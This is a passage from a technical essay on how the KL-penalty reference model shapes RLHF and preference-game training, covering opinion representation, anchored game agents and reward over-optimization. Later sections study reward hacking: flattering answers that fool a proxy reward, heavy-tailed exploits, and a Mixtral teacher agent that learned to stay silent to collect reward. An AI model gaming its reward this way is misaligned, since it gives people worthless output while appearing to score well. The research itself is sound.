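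If the reference model gives y₂ 91% of the time and each of the others 1%, the trained policy does the same. People would prefer y₁ to the trained policy's answers 86% of the time. More comparisons would not help, since the rewards already fit the data as well as any rewards can. The preference game responds to a cycle, as the earlier table of equilibria showed, but it also returns μ when every pair is tied.

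Sampling comparisons from the reference model instead would break the tie, but the reference model would still influence the result. In the three-response cycle where μ gives X 80% of the time, most comparisons would involve X. Z beats X, so Z would have the highest Borda score. If the reference model favored Y, the same population would produce a different winner.

Exact ties are rare, but the reference model also determines the outcome when opinion is closely divided. If it is nine times as likely to answer B as A, RLHF at τ = 0.1 makes A the more common answer only when more than 55% of people prefer A. At τ = 0.25 the threshold is 63%, still below the 72% that the preference game required at τ = 0.1. Opinion on contested political questions is often split this closely, and people are most likely to ask whose opinion a model's answer represents on those questions.

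*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment using Pew Research Center survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The researchers first trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, and varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from none to all. They then trained each copy further, again on data with varying shares, and measured how often its answers matched the Democratic majority rather than the Republican one.

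When the further training used DPO on a balanced mixture, the copies stayed close to their starting point. The tied-reward argument predicts this, because DPO measures its implied rewards relative to the starting model, and balanced comparisons do not favor moving away from it. Liu and colleagues needed a clear majority of examples from the other party to bring a strongly partisan copy back to the middle. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the new data, removed the old leaning in all eleven copies with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic.

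The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty. No mixture could restore balance in some sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's signal is weak when nearly all the sampled answers are the same, because their rewards then hardly differ and the method has little to learn from. This explanation does not involve a reference model.

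### Several references

A developer who worries about relying on one reference model could use several. The analysis of multiple reference models gives an exact solution for this case. If the penalty is a weighted sum of KL divergences from μ₁, …, μ_K, with weights that sum to one, the best policy is the ordinary RLHF policy with the logarithmic pool of the references in place of μ. This pool is a true compromise among the references. People's preferences then multiply the pool, as before, so agreement between people and the pool still counts twice.

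Each reference model has something close to a veto over the compromise. Suppose one reference model gives A half the time and another gives it once in 10,000 tries. With equal weights, the pooled reference gives A about 1% of the time. If the second model never gives A, neither does the pool, however common A is in the first and however much people like it. Penalizing the forward KL divergence instead produces a linear pool, which gives A 25% of the time in both cases. A developer who adds references to broaden the range of views would want the forward penalty, since the usual one keeps only what all the references have in common.

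When the references disagree, no policy can match them all. If one gives A 90% of the time and the other 10%, the identity above shows that every policy has an average divergence of at least 0.51 nats from the two. Someone also still has to choose which models to include and how much weight to give each.

### Could it be a bargain?

People often reach compromises by bargaining, and the reference model resembles the fallback that takes effect if bargaining fails. In John Nash's bargaining solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback.

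The reference model μ cannot be one of the parties to the compromise. A party whose interest was to keep the policy close to μ would already get its best outcome from the fallback, which is μ, so it would reject any change. The parties would have to be the people whose preferences are at stake, and μ would be the policy they get if they do not agree.

On that reading, nobody should end up worse off than under μ, because anyone who would lose could refuse. The anchored equilibrium does not meet this condition. In the 70–30 example with μ(A) = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, people who prefer B get it 90% of the time under the reference model and 55% of the time after training. With only two responses and opposed preferences, every change makes somebody worse off, so a bargain that needed everyone's consent would leave μ unchanged.

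Bargaining can benefit both sides when a third response is good for both. Suppose half the population values A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0, while the other half values B at 1, C at 0.8 and A at 0. The reference model μ gives A and B 49.5% of the time each and C only 1%, so each person gets an average utility of about 0.50. Always giving C, which is Nash's bargaining solution, would raise that to 0.80 for everyone.

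Neither RLHF nor the preference game finds this solution if people always choose the response they value more. The population splits evenly on every pair of responses, so both methods return μ and give C 1% of the time. C is the best bargain because of the strength of people's preferences, which the comparisons don't record. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population. A developer could then optimize a product of utilities directly, which standard training does not do.

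The population accepts the change in a weaker sense, since people on average prefer the anchored equilibrium to μ, as shown earlier. This is more like winning a vote against the status quo than negotiating a deal, and people have no say over τ, which fixes how far the policy may move from μ.

### Whose views does the reference carry?

A compromise with the reference model might still be defensible if the model represented someone. It could represent the many people who wrote the text on which it was first trained, or those who wrote the demonstrations that taught it to follow instructions. It could also represent the developer, who chose both sets of texts and then chose to penalize departures from the resulting model.

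In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American survey data and found that the models represented some groups' opinions better than others'. According to the summary in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), representation varied with education, religion and socioeconomic status, and the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to those of the demographic groups that supplied the annotations. The paper also cites later studies that found models closer to Western values and to left-leaning positions, and warns that studies reporting representative results often tested only a narrow set of demographic groups.

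Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models, trained only to predict text, with their post-trained versions. They asked each model 59 survey questions about the economy, let it answer freely many times, and had another model sort the answers into the survey's categories. To make the base models' answers match the American public's, 25% to 27% of the probability would have to move from one category to another, compared with 37% to 46% for the post-trained models. Spreading the answers evenly over the four categories would have scored 27%, so the base models were hardly better on this measure. They clearly beat the even spread on a second measure, which gives credit for choosing a neighboring category.

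The base models also reproduced the pattern of differences between groups such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes, but at about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models exaggerated the differences roughly twofold. When Grief-Albert and colleagues instead asked the models to predict the percentages, the post-trained models generally did better. A model can thus predict public opinion fairly accurately even when its own answers do not reflect it. The KL penalty depends only on how often the reference model gives each answer, so it keeps the policy close to those frequencies and makes no use of the model's predictions.

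A base model therefore has some claim, though a rough one, to reflect a wide public, but the usual reference model has also been trained on demonstrations. The study by Liu and colleagues suggests that these can outweigh all earlier training. It used eleven copies of Llama with the same pretraining. After one round of supervised fine-tuning, their agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending only on the answers in the fine-tuning data. The effect was smaller on questions that the data did not cover, and it leveled off once one party supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Still, whoever selects the demonstrations can largely decide the reference model's opinions on the topics those demonstrations cover.

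Developers may not know they have made such a choice. Liu and colleagues found that a model's partisan leaning passed to smaller models trained on its outputs, even when those outputs contained no explicit questions of opinion. A company that builds its reference from another company's open model could inherit opinions that neither company meant to include.

### Can a reference model have standing?

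Knowing where the reference model's opinions come from would not show that they deserve weight. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values. They argue that the field hardly addresses whose values are at issue. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide how a system should behave. Coyne applies these roles mainly to annotators, but we can also ask which of them would suit a reference model.

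InstructGPT's labelers are best described as an extension of the researchers' own judgment. The InstructGPT paper states that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and the researchers tended to reject labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A reference model built from such labelers' demonstrations represents the company, and so do the comparisons. The final policy is then a compromise between two versions of the company's own judgment. This may be fine for some questions. Coyne argues that developers have a legitimate interest in how their product talks and don't need anyone else's permission on matters of style, such as whether a model sounds excited or neutral.

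If a reference model were treated as evidence, it would deserve weight in proportion to its reliability and its independence from the annotators. The KL penalty accounts for neither, since τ is the same for a question about medication as for one about music. Coyne does see pretraining data as a source of evidence in constitutional AI, where a language model judges whether a response complies with written principles. But there the model has to interpret words like "harmful", and the KL penalty doesn't use the reference model that way.

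A compromise between two parties seems to require that both have authority, and the reference model has the weakest claim to it. On Coyne's account, annotators can have authority, somewhat like a small legislature, if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. The people who wrote the reference model's pretraining text were not a representative sample of any population, and they were not deciding how a model should behave. The people who wrote its demonstrations were employees or contractors following instructions.

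This matters most when a developer treats annotators as an authority. Coyne considers it flatly inconsistent to combine authority with extension, because annotators cannot decide independently if the designers overrule them when they deviate. A penalty toward a reference model that the developer built has a similar effect, though it is less visible than discarding votes. Coyne recommends the authority model for political controversies, where opinion is often so evenly divided that the reference model determines the answer. A company that described the result as the public's decision would claim a legitimacy that its method does not provide. Coyne calls this mismatch misattribution, and warns that it can make the developer's responsibility appear to pass to the annotators.

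### The status quo objection

Anchoring gives an advantage to whatever the model already does. Critics can object that this advantage needs a justification, and that the current model's existence does not provide one. If the demonstrations had happened to favor B instead of A, the argument for staying close to the reference model would be just as strong, but it would support B. It therefore gives no reason to prefer A.

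Defenders can reply that some default is unavoidable. Annotators see only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and when they are evenly divided, something other than their votes has to determine the policy. A uniform default would produce nonsense. The reference model at least writes readable sentences, and much of what it does, such as answering in the language of the question, was never put to a vote because it is uncontroversial.

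This is a good defense of anchoring how a model writes, but not of anchoring which side it takes. The two can be separated, at least in principle. Suppose a developer adjusts the reference model so that A and B are equally likely overall, but keeps the relative probabilities of the different wordings within each answer. If people care only about the answer and not the wording, RLHF at τ = 1 then gives A exactly 70% of the time when 70% of people prefer it, and half the time when they are evenly split. The text remains as readable as before, and the critics' test no longer gives grounds for objection, because swapping A and B would leave the reference unchanged.

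Liu and colleagues' results suggest that developers can come close to such a reference, since supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture usually produced models with no strong leaning toward either group. But applying DPO to these models with data that favored one group made them favor that group even more than the data did.

A balanced reference also requires someone to list the positions on each question and decide which of them should start with equal shares. Equal shares seem reasonable for two popular views on taxation, but not for the views that the Earth is round and that it is flat. A developer could leave these decisions to a representative panel, which would give the reference model some of the standing it now lacks. The developer should then draw the panel and the annotators from different groups, or their shared opinions would count twice in the policy.

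## What can the reference policy know that the preference data do not?

A reference policy deserves weight in training if it contains true information that the preference comparisons leave out, even if it has no authority. A policy kept close to it could then serve people's intentions better than the exact solution of the game defined by the measured preferences.

### Conventions

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 if both keep to their own left or both to their own right, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs don't favor either side, so "everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria. An agent that learns by playing against copies of itself (self-play) can end up with either. If it learns to keep left where 90% of people keep right, it will get past only one driver in ten.

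Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest case in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An agent that learned to cooperate by conversing freely with only itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Records of human behavior contain the missing information. Suppose a policy μ imitates the drivers and keeps right 90% of the time, and we subtract τ from each player's payoff for each nat of divergence from μ. Each player then chooses a side with probability proportional to μ(side)·exp(u(side)/τ), where u is the chance that the other player chooses the same side. In the only equilibrium at τ = 0.2, both players keep right 99.9% of the time. The convention comes from μ, and the payoffs make the equilibrium policy follow it more consistently than people do.

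A weaker anchor may not be enough to determine the result, because a second equilibrium appears below about τ = 0.18. At τ = 0.1, the players in this second equilibrium keep left 99.96% of the time, and the result depends on where training starts. The preference game always has a single anchored equilibrium, but the proof relies on the two payoffs adding up to a constant, which they don't in this game.

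### Diplomacy

Researchers at Meta developed this idea in 2021 and 2022 with the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and move at the same time. Their units can support other players' units, so a player has to guess who will cooperate. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL. They first trained a network to imitate the moves in human games, then used it as μ and gave each player the payoff

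$$u(\pi,\pi_{\text{others}})-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

On each turn, piKL considers up to 30 moves for each player, chosen as the most likely under the imitation network. A second network estimates how well each combination of moves would turn out. The search then repeatedly adjusts every player's policy toward the one given by the anchored equilibrium formula, with each move's expected payoff in place of the win rate.

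Jacob and colleagues measured how often each method predicted the moves in 226 held-out human games, and how well it scored over 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. At τ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With a smaller penalty, τ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty on both measures, by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

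The gain in strength is less certain than the gain in accuracy. In games among a pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9% of the points and the best search without a penalty averaged 31.3%, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors. The search without a penalty also took its candidate moves from the imitation network, so human play influenced it too. DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

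Anchored search also helped in chess, where players have nobody to coordinate with. An imitation network for players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and search anchored to that network predicted 54.3%. People rely on both habit and planning, and the network captures their habits but plans poorly.

### A tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL from search to training and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. It models the other players as differing in how closely they follow human habits, with τ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves at τ = 0.0001, where the anchor has little direct effect, so the anchor mainly describes the other players.

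The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. In each game, one agent played with six people, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was. The organizers paid participants by the hour, so nobody had a financial reason to collude. Four agents played 50 games each. The table gives their places among the 43 participants with at least five games, ranked by Elo, a rating that also accounts for the strength of the opposition. With seven players, an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

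| Participant | Rank | Average score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the values of τ used during training. BRBot also learned from human data, but only to predict the other players. It was trained to do as well as possible against the imitation network, with nothing keeping its own moves close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or to distinguish it clearly from BRBot. In a larger set of games among agents, Diplodocus clearly outperformed BRBot, scoring 28% to 29% compared with 18%.

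DORA's poor result is more informative, because a version of it had reached superhuman strength in two-player Diplomacy without any human data. In a two-player game with opposed interests, an equilibrium policy is safe whatever conventions the opponent follows. That guarantee doesn't hold with seven players and shifting alliances. Starting from human play didn't solve the problem either, because an agent that began with the imitation network but had no anchor drifted away from human play as it trained.

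This limits what the tournament implies for preference training. The preference game has two players with opposed interests, and both are policies, so playing it well doesn't require knowing any human convention. In Diplodocus, μ predicts what the other players will do, whereas in NLHF it is the model's own earlier behavior, which need not predict the annotators' choices. The argument from conventions applies to NLHF only to the extent that the reference model has learned things about how people write and what they mean that the comparisons don't already test.

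### Later anchored agents

The card game Hanabi is fully cooperative, and players depend on shared ways of giving hints. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained an agent to play well with a model of human players while staying close to human moves. Without this anchor to human play, such an agent can discover odd actions that make the model play slightly better but would confuse a person. The anchored agent did better than human experts when both played with unfamiliar partners. It also did better than an unanchored agent when the partners were experts. The anchor protects against errors in the human model, much as a KL penalty is meant to protect against errors in a reward model.

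The penalty has this effect only if it is strong enough. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that, in another Hanabi experiment, agents with a penalty weight of 0 or 0.01 moved much further from the imitation policy than agents with larger weights.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data an anchor needs. Their simulated drivers earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. This reward did not forbid driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The researchers combined about 60 years of simulated self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human driving, then tested the resulting policy among replayed human traffic.

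| Human data for the anchor | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 30 hours did no better on that measure. A policy trained mainly by imitation, on 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. So little data was enough because self-play had already taught the agents to steer and avoid obstacles, and they lacked only the local driving habits. But every anchored version left the road more often than the unanchored one, and with only ten minutes of data the total number of collisions rose. The replayed cars couldn't react to the agent, so the test only approximates driving among people.

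A language model's reference policy also has abilities that the comparisons never test. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of earlier skills closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task (R² = 0.96). This supports staying close to the reference, though a penalty may not be necessary, because reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tended to stay close anyway. InstructGPT's training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text because performance on standard language benchmarks had fallen.

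### Over-optimization

The more common argument for anchoring language models is that rewards contain errors. Training a policy to maximize a flawed reward may improve its true quality at first and then reduce it, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a substitute for human judgment. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called it the "gold" model. They used its judgments to train smaller proxy models, then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Writing d for the square root of KL(π‖μ), they found that the gold reward after reinforcement learning followed

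$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Beyond this point, the proxy's score keeps rising and the gold score falls. Larger proxies had a smaller b and therefore a later peak.

Another method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from μ and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. Its gold reward followed d(a − bd), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so no single KL limit in nats is safe for every method.

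Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of methods that train directly on comparisons.

These curves support staying near the reference but are weaker evidence for the penalty itself. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from μ, policies trained with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without one. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, the useful information is how far to move from μ, and the penalty is only one way to stop at that distance.

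How far to optimize depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

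Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model. Each response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the policy looks for the best one. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, the average gain over μ cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2M)\}},$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2M), moving further from μ cannot raise this limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow with the logarithm of the data.

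To translate this into a value of τ, suppose the fitted reward is accurate and follows the same bell curve under μ. The RLHF policy is then σ²/(2τ²) nats from μ, and setting this distance equal to log(1 + 2M) gives τ = σ/√(2 log(1 + 2M)). With a thousand comparisons τ is about 0.26σ, and with a million it is still 0.19σ. In the earlier insurance argument, τ fell much faster, as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, because annotators kept comparing the same two responses. Here most new comparisons involve new responses, so each response is still compared only a few times.

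Both experiments use an AI model's judgments as the ground truth, so they show how a proxy differs from that model, but not how either differs from human judgments.

### The best τ for a mistaken reward

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time, and a flattering but useless answer 0.1% of the time. The good answer is worth 1 to people and the other two are worth 0. The fitted reward matches these values for the ordinary and good answers but is 2 for the flattering one.

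Write x for exp(1/τ). The RLHF policy gives the three answers in the proportions 0.9, 0.099x and 0.001x², so its true value, which is the probability of the good answer, is

$$V=\frac{0.099\,x}{0.9+0.099\,x+0.001\,x^2}=\frac{0.099}{0.9/x+0.099+0.001\,x}.$$

V is largest when 0.9/x + 0.001x is smallest, which happens when the two terms are equal. Then x² = 900, so x = 30 and τ = 1/log 30, or about 0.294.

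| τ | KL from μ (nats) | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | Estimated reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 76% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.294 | 1.84 | 19% | 62% | 19% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 4.18 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

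The true value rises and then falls, as in the experiments, while the estimated reward only rises. Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes the estimated reward would always give the flattering answer and be worth nothing, making it the worst policy for people. The anchored policy with the best τ is worth 0.62.

The anchor helps more when μ rarely gives the overrated, flattering answer. If μ gave it once in a million tries and the good answer about 10% of the time, the best τ would be 0.146 and the policy would give the good answer 98% of the time. If μ instead gave each answer 10% of the time, the best τ would be 0.96 and the policy would give the good answer only 15% of the time. Developers often worry about flattery because people write it and annotators reward it. A reference model trained on the same people's writing may already flatter too often for the penalty to help much.

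The calculation also required knowing the true values. Suppose the third answer is an unusual insight with a true value of 2, rather than flattery. The reward and reference model are unchanged, so every τ gives the same policy as before. At τ = 0.294, people now get an average of 1.00 when they could have had 2. The developer can't determine which case applies from μ or the fitted reward, and needs a separate check, such as careful judgments of the trained policy's own answers.

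### When rewards have heavy tails

The flattering answer's reward was wrong by only 2, but when errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues construct an example that shows how.

Suppose that under μ the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for large t. A policy could raise the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% and otherwise behave like μ. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, and the policy's KL divergence from μ is about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead raises the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The divergence shrinks toward zero as the reward threshold rises, and the same construction works for any gain in place of 10, so the penalized objective has no maximum for any τ.

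If the extreme rewards are errors, people gain nothing from them. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, except for an occasional response with an extremely high score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With a light tail, making extreme rewards more likely requires a large KL divergence from the reference model. If the probability of a reward above t were exp(−t) under the reference model, raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 9.9 nats.

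Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the open reward models they tested, and they also searched directly for strings of text with high rewards. A policy that gave the best string found 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search found no way to raise the average reward substantially with a small divergence from the reference model, though it cannot rule out strings with higher rewards.

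Light-tailed errors do not fully protect against over-optimization, since Gao and colleagues observed it in ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues prove a guarantee for light-tailed errors, but it also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, which they suspect fails in practice. Features that raise a reward by mistake, such as length or flattery, may also make a response worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

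Limiting the reward, as win rates do automatically, prevents the runaway case but can introduce other errors. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

### Closeness to an imitator

A reference model only imitates the people whose behavior it is meant to preserve. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still behave differently from those people.

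Part of the reason is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, which ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but not that it avoids what people never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. For a policy identical to the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is 0 but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

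This matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a cautious imitator cannot rule much out. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behavior and gives shorter explanations more weight. One explanation might be that people act normally, and another that they act normally until some event that has never happened, then do whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit all past behavior equally well, so past data cannot separate them. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it gets 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first, or about a millionth as much.

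When the event occurs, a policy can switch to maximizing reward and add at most about 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, to its total divergence from the reference policy, however long it continues. At τ = 0.1 the total penalty is at most about 1.39, which a long stream of extra reward can easily exceed. More training data help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

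They looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The model without this training played the student and also served as the reference. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for 256 tokens of conversation instead of a penalty.

With 20 nats of divergence from the reference model, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which the agent could keep collecting while both speakers stayed silent. Most of the divergence came at the start. After a few silences, the reference model also assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with this agent and in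 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version.

A total divergence of ten nats allows a policy to do consistently what μ does in about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent throughout. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal imitator. It does show that developers should look at the total divergence over a conversation rather than only the average per token, which was tiny here.

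Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of people's behavior assigns to it. If one explanation gives an action a probability of 2% and another gives it 0%, averaging them equally gives 1%, but the pessimistic reference gives 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the reference never gives an action more probability than people do, so staying close to it also keeps the policy close to people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

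### Information or inertia?

With a KL penalty, a response that μ gives ten times as often as another gets a bonus of 2.3τ over it. The bonus carries information about quality only if, among responses with the same estimated reward, those that μ gives more often tend to be better. A developer could test this by asking careful judges to compare pairs of responses with equal estimated rewards but very different probabilities under μ. If the judges showed no preference for the more common response, the bonus would merely keep the policy closer to μ.

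The flattering answer passes this test because its reward is too high and it has low probability under μ. Keeping right passes because μ records what other drivers do. The wording of an opinion usually fails because longer texts are less probable under μ, whether or not people like them. The unusual insight fails badly because the rarer answer is better.

μ also adds little to the 70–30 choice between A and B once enough people have compared the two directly, because their answers leave little error to correct. For responses that nobody has compared, μ may be the best evidence available, but Cohen and colleagues show that it becomes a guess when the situation is also new to the reference model. The reference therefore adds the most in situations that are common in its training data but rare in the comparisons.

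## Does the intended solution appear once the anchor is removed?

Some researchers treat the anchored equilibrium as an artifact and try to remove it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, argue that methods that stop at this equilibrium fail to capture "true human preferences", and they aim for the maximal lottery instead. Their method still uses a KL penalty during training, because training without one causes a different problem.

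### Why plain training goes in circles

Mirror descent is the standard way to look for an equilibrium. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t)), where π_t is the current policy and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This makes responses that beat the current policy more likely.

Without the anchor, training never settles down in the earlier majority cycle, where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Suppose it starts from a policy that gives X 80% of the time and Y and Z 10% each. Z's probability grows because Z beats X. Once Z is common, Y's probability grows, and then X's. With very small steps, the product of the three probabilities stays at its starting value of 0.008, and Z, Y and X keep reaching 80% in turn. Each time one does, some rival wins 61.7% of comparisons against the policy, the same as at the start.

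Larger steps make things worse. Let ν be the uniform mix, which is the maximal lottery here. One step changes KL(ν‖π_t) by

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\!\left[e^{\eta(P(y\succ\pi_t)-1/2)}\right]-\eta\left(P(\nu\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right).$$

The second term is zero because ν ties with every policy. The first term is never negative because the exponents average zero under π_t and the exponential is convex. The policy therefore spirals away from the equilibrium.

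Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) prove in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that a continuous-time version of such training also cycles in games with hidden information, such as poker, when the equilibrium gives every action some probability. The average of the policies over training does converge, but to use it, a developer would have to keep every version of the language model and pick one at random for each response.

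A fixed penalty stops the cycling. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, call the reference policy a magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. For the preference game its update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\left[\pi_t(y)\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+\eta\tau}}.$$

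Each step combines the current policy with μ, then rewards the responses that win. If η is small enough relative to τ, the KL divergence from the anchored equilibrium to the policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step, so the policy itself converges to that equilibrium without averaging.

Convergence is slow when the penalty is weak, which is also when the anchored equilibrium is closest to the maximal lottery. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar guarantee for a closely related update. With the largest step size its theorem allows, the divergence is guaranteed to halve within about 70 steps at τ = 0.1, but only within about 6,900 steps at τ = 0.01.

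### Moving the reference

Perolat and colleagues avoid this trade-off by moving the reference. Training first finds the anchored equilibrium for the original μ. That equilibrium becomes the new reference, training finds the equilibrium anchored to it, and so on. Writing π₀ for μ and π_k for the equilibrium of round k, each round solves

$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_k(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi_{k+1})}{\tau}\right).$$

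In the two-response example where 70% of people prefer A and μ gives it 10% of the time, each round at τ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by 7.4. Over four rounds, its probability rises from 10% to 45%, 86%, 98% and 99.7%. Running k rounds at τ gives the same policy as one round at τ/k, so two rounds at τ = 0.1 are equivalent to one at τ = 0.05.

The cycle takes a less direct route. The table starts from the same 80–10–10 policy and uses τ = 0.1 throughout.

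| Round | X | Y | Z | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original reference | 80% | 10% | 10% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 30.0% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 58.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 35.2% | 46.3% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 43.8% | 33.6% | 51.8% |

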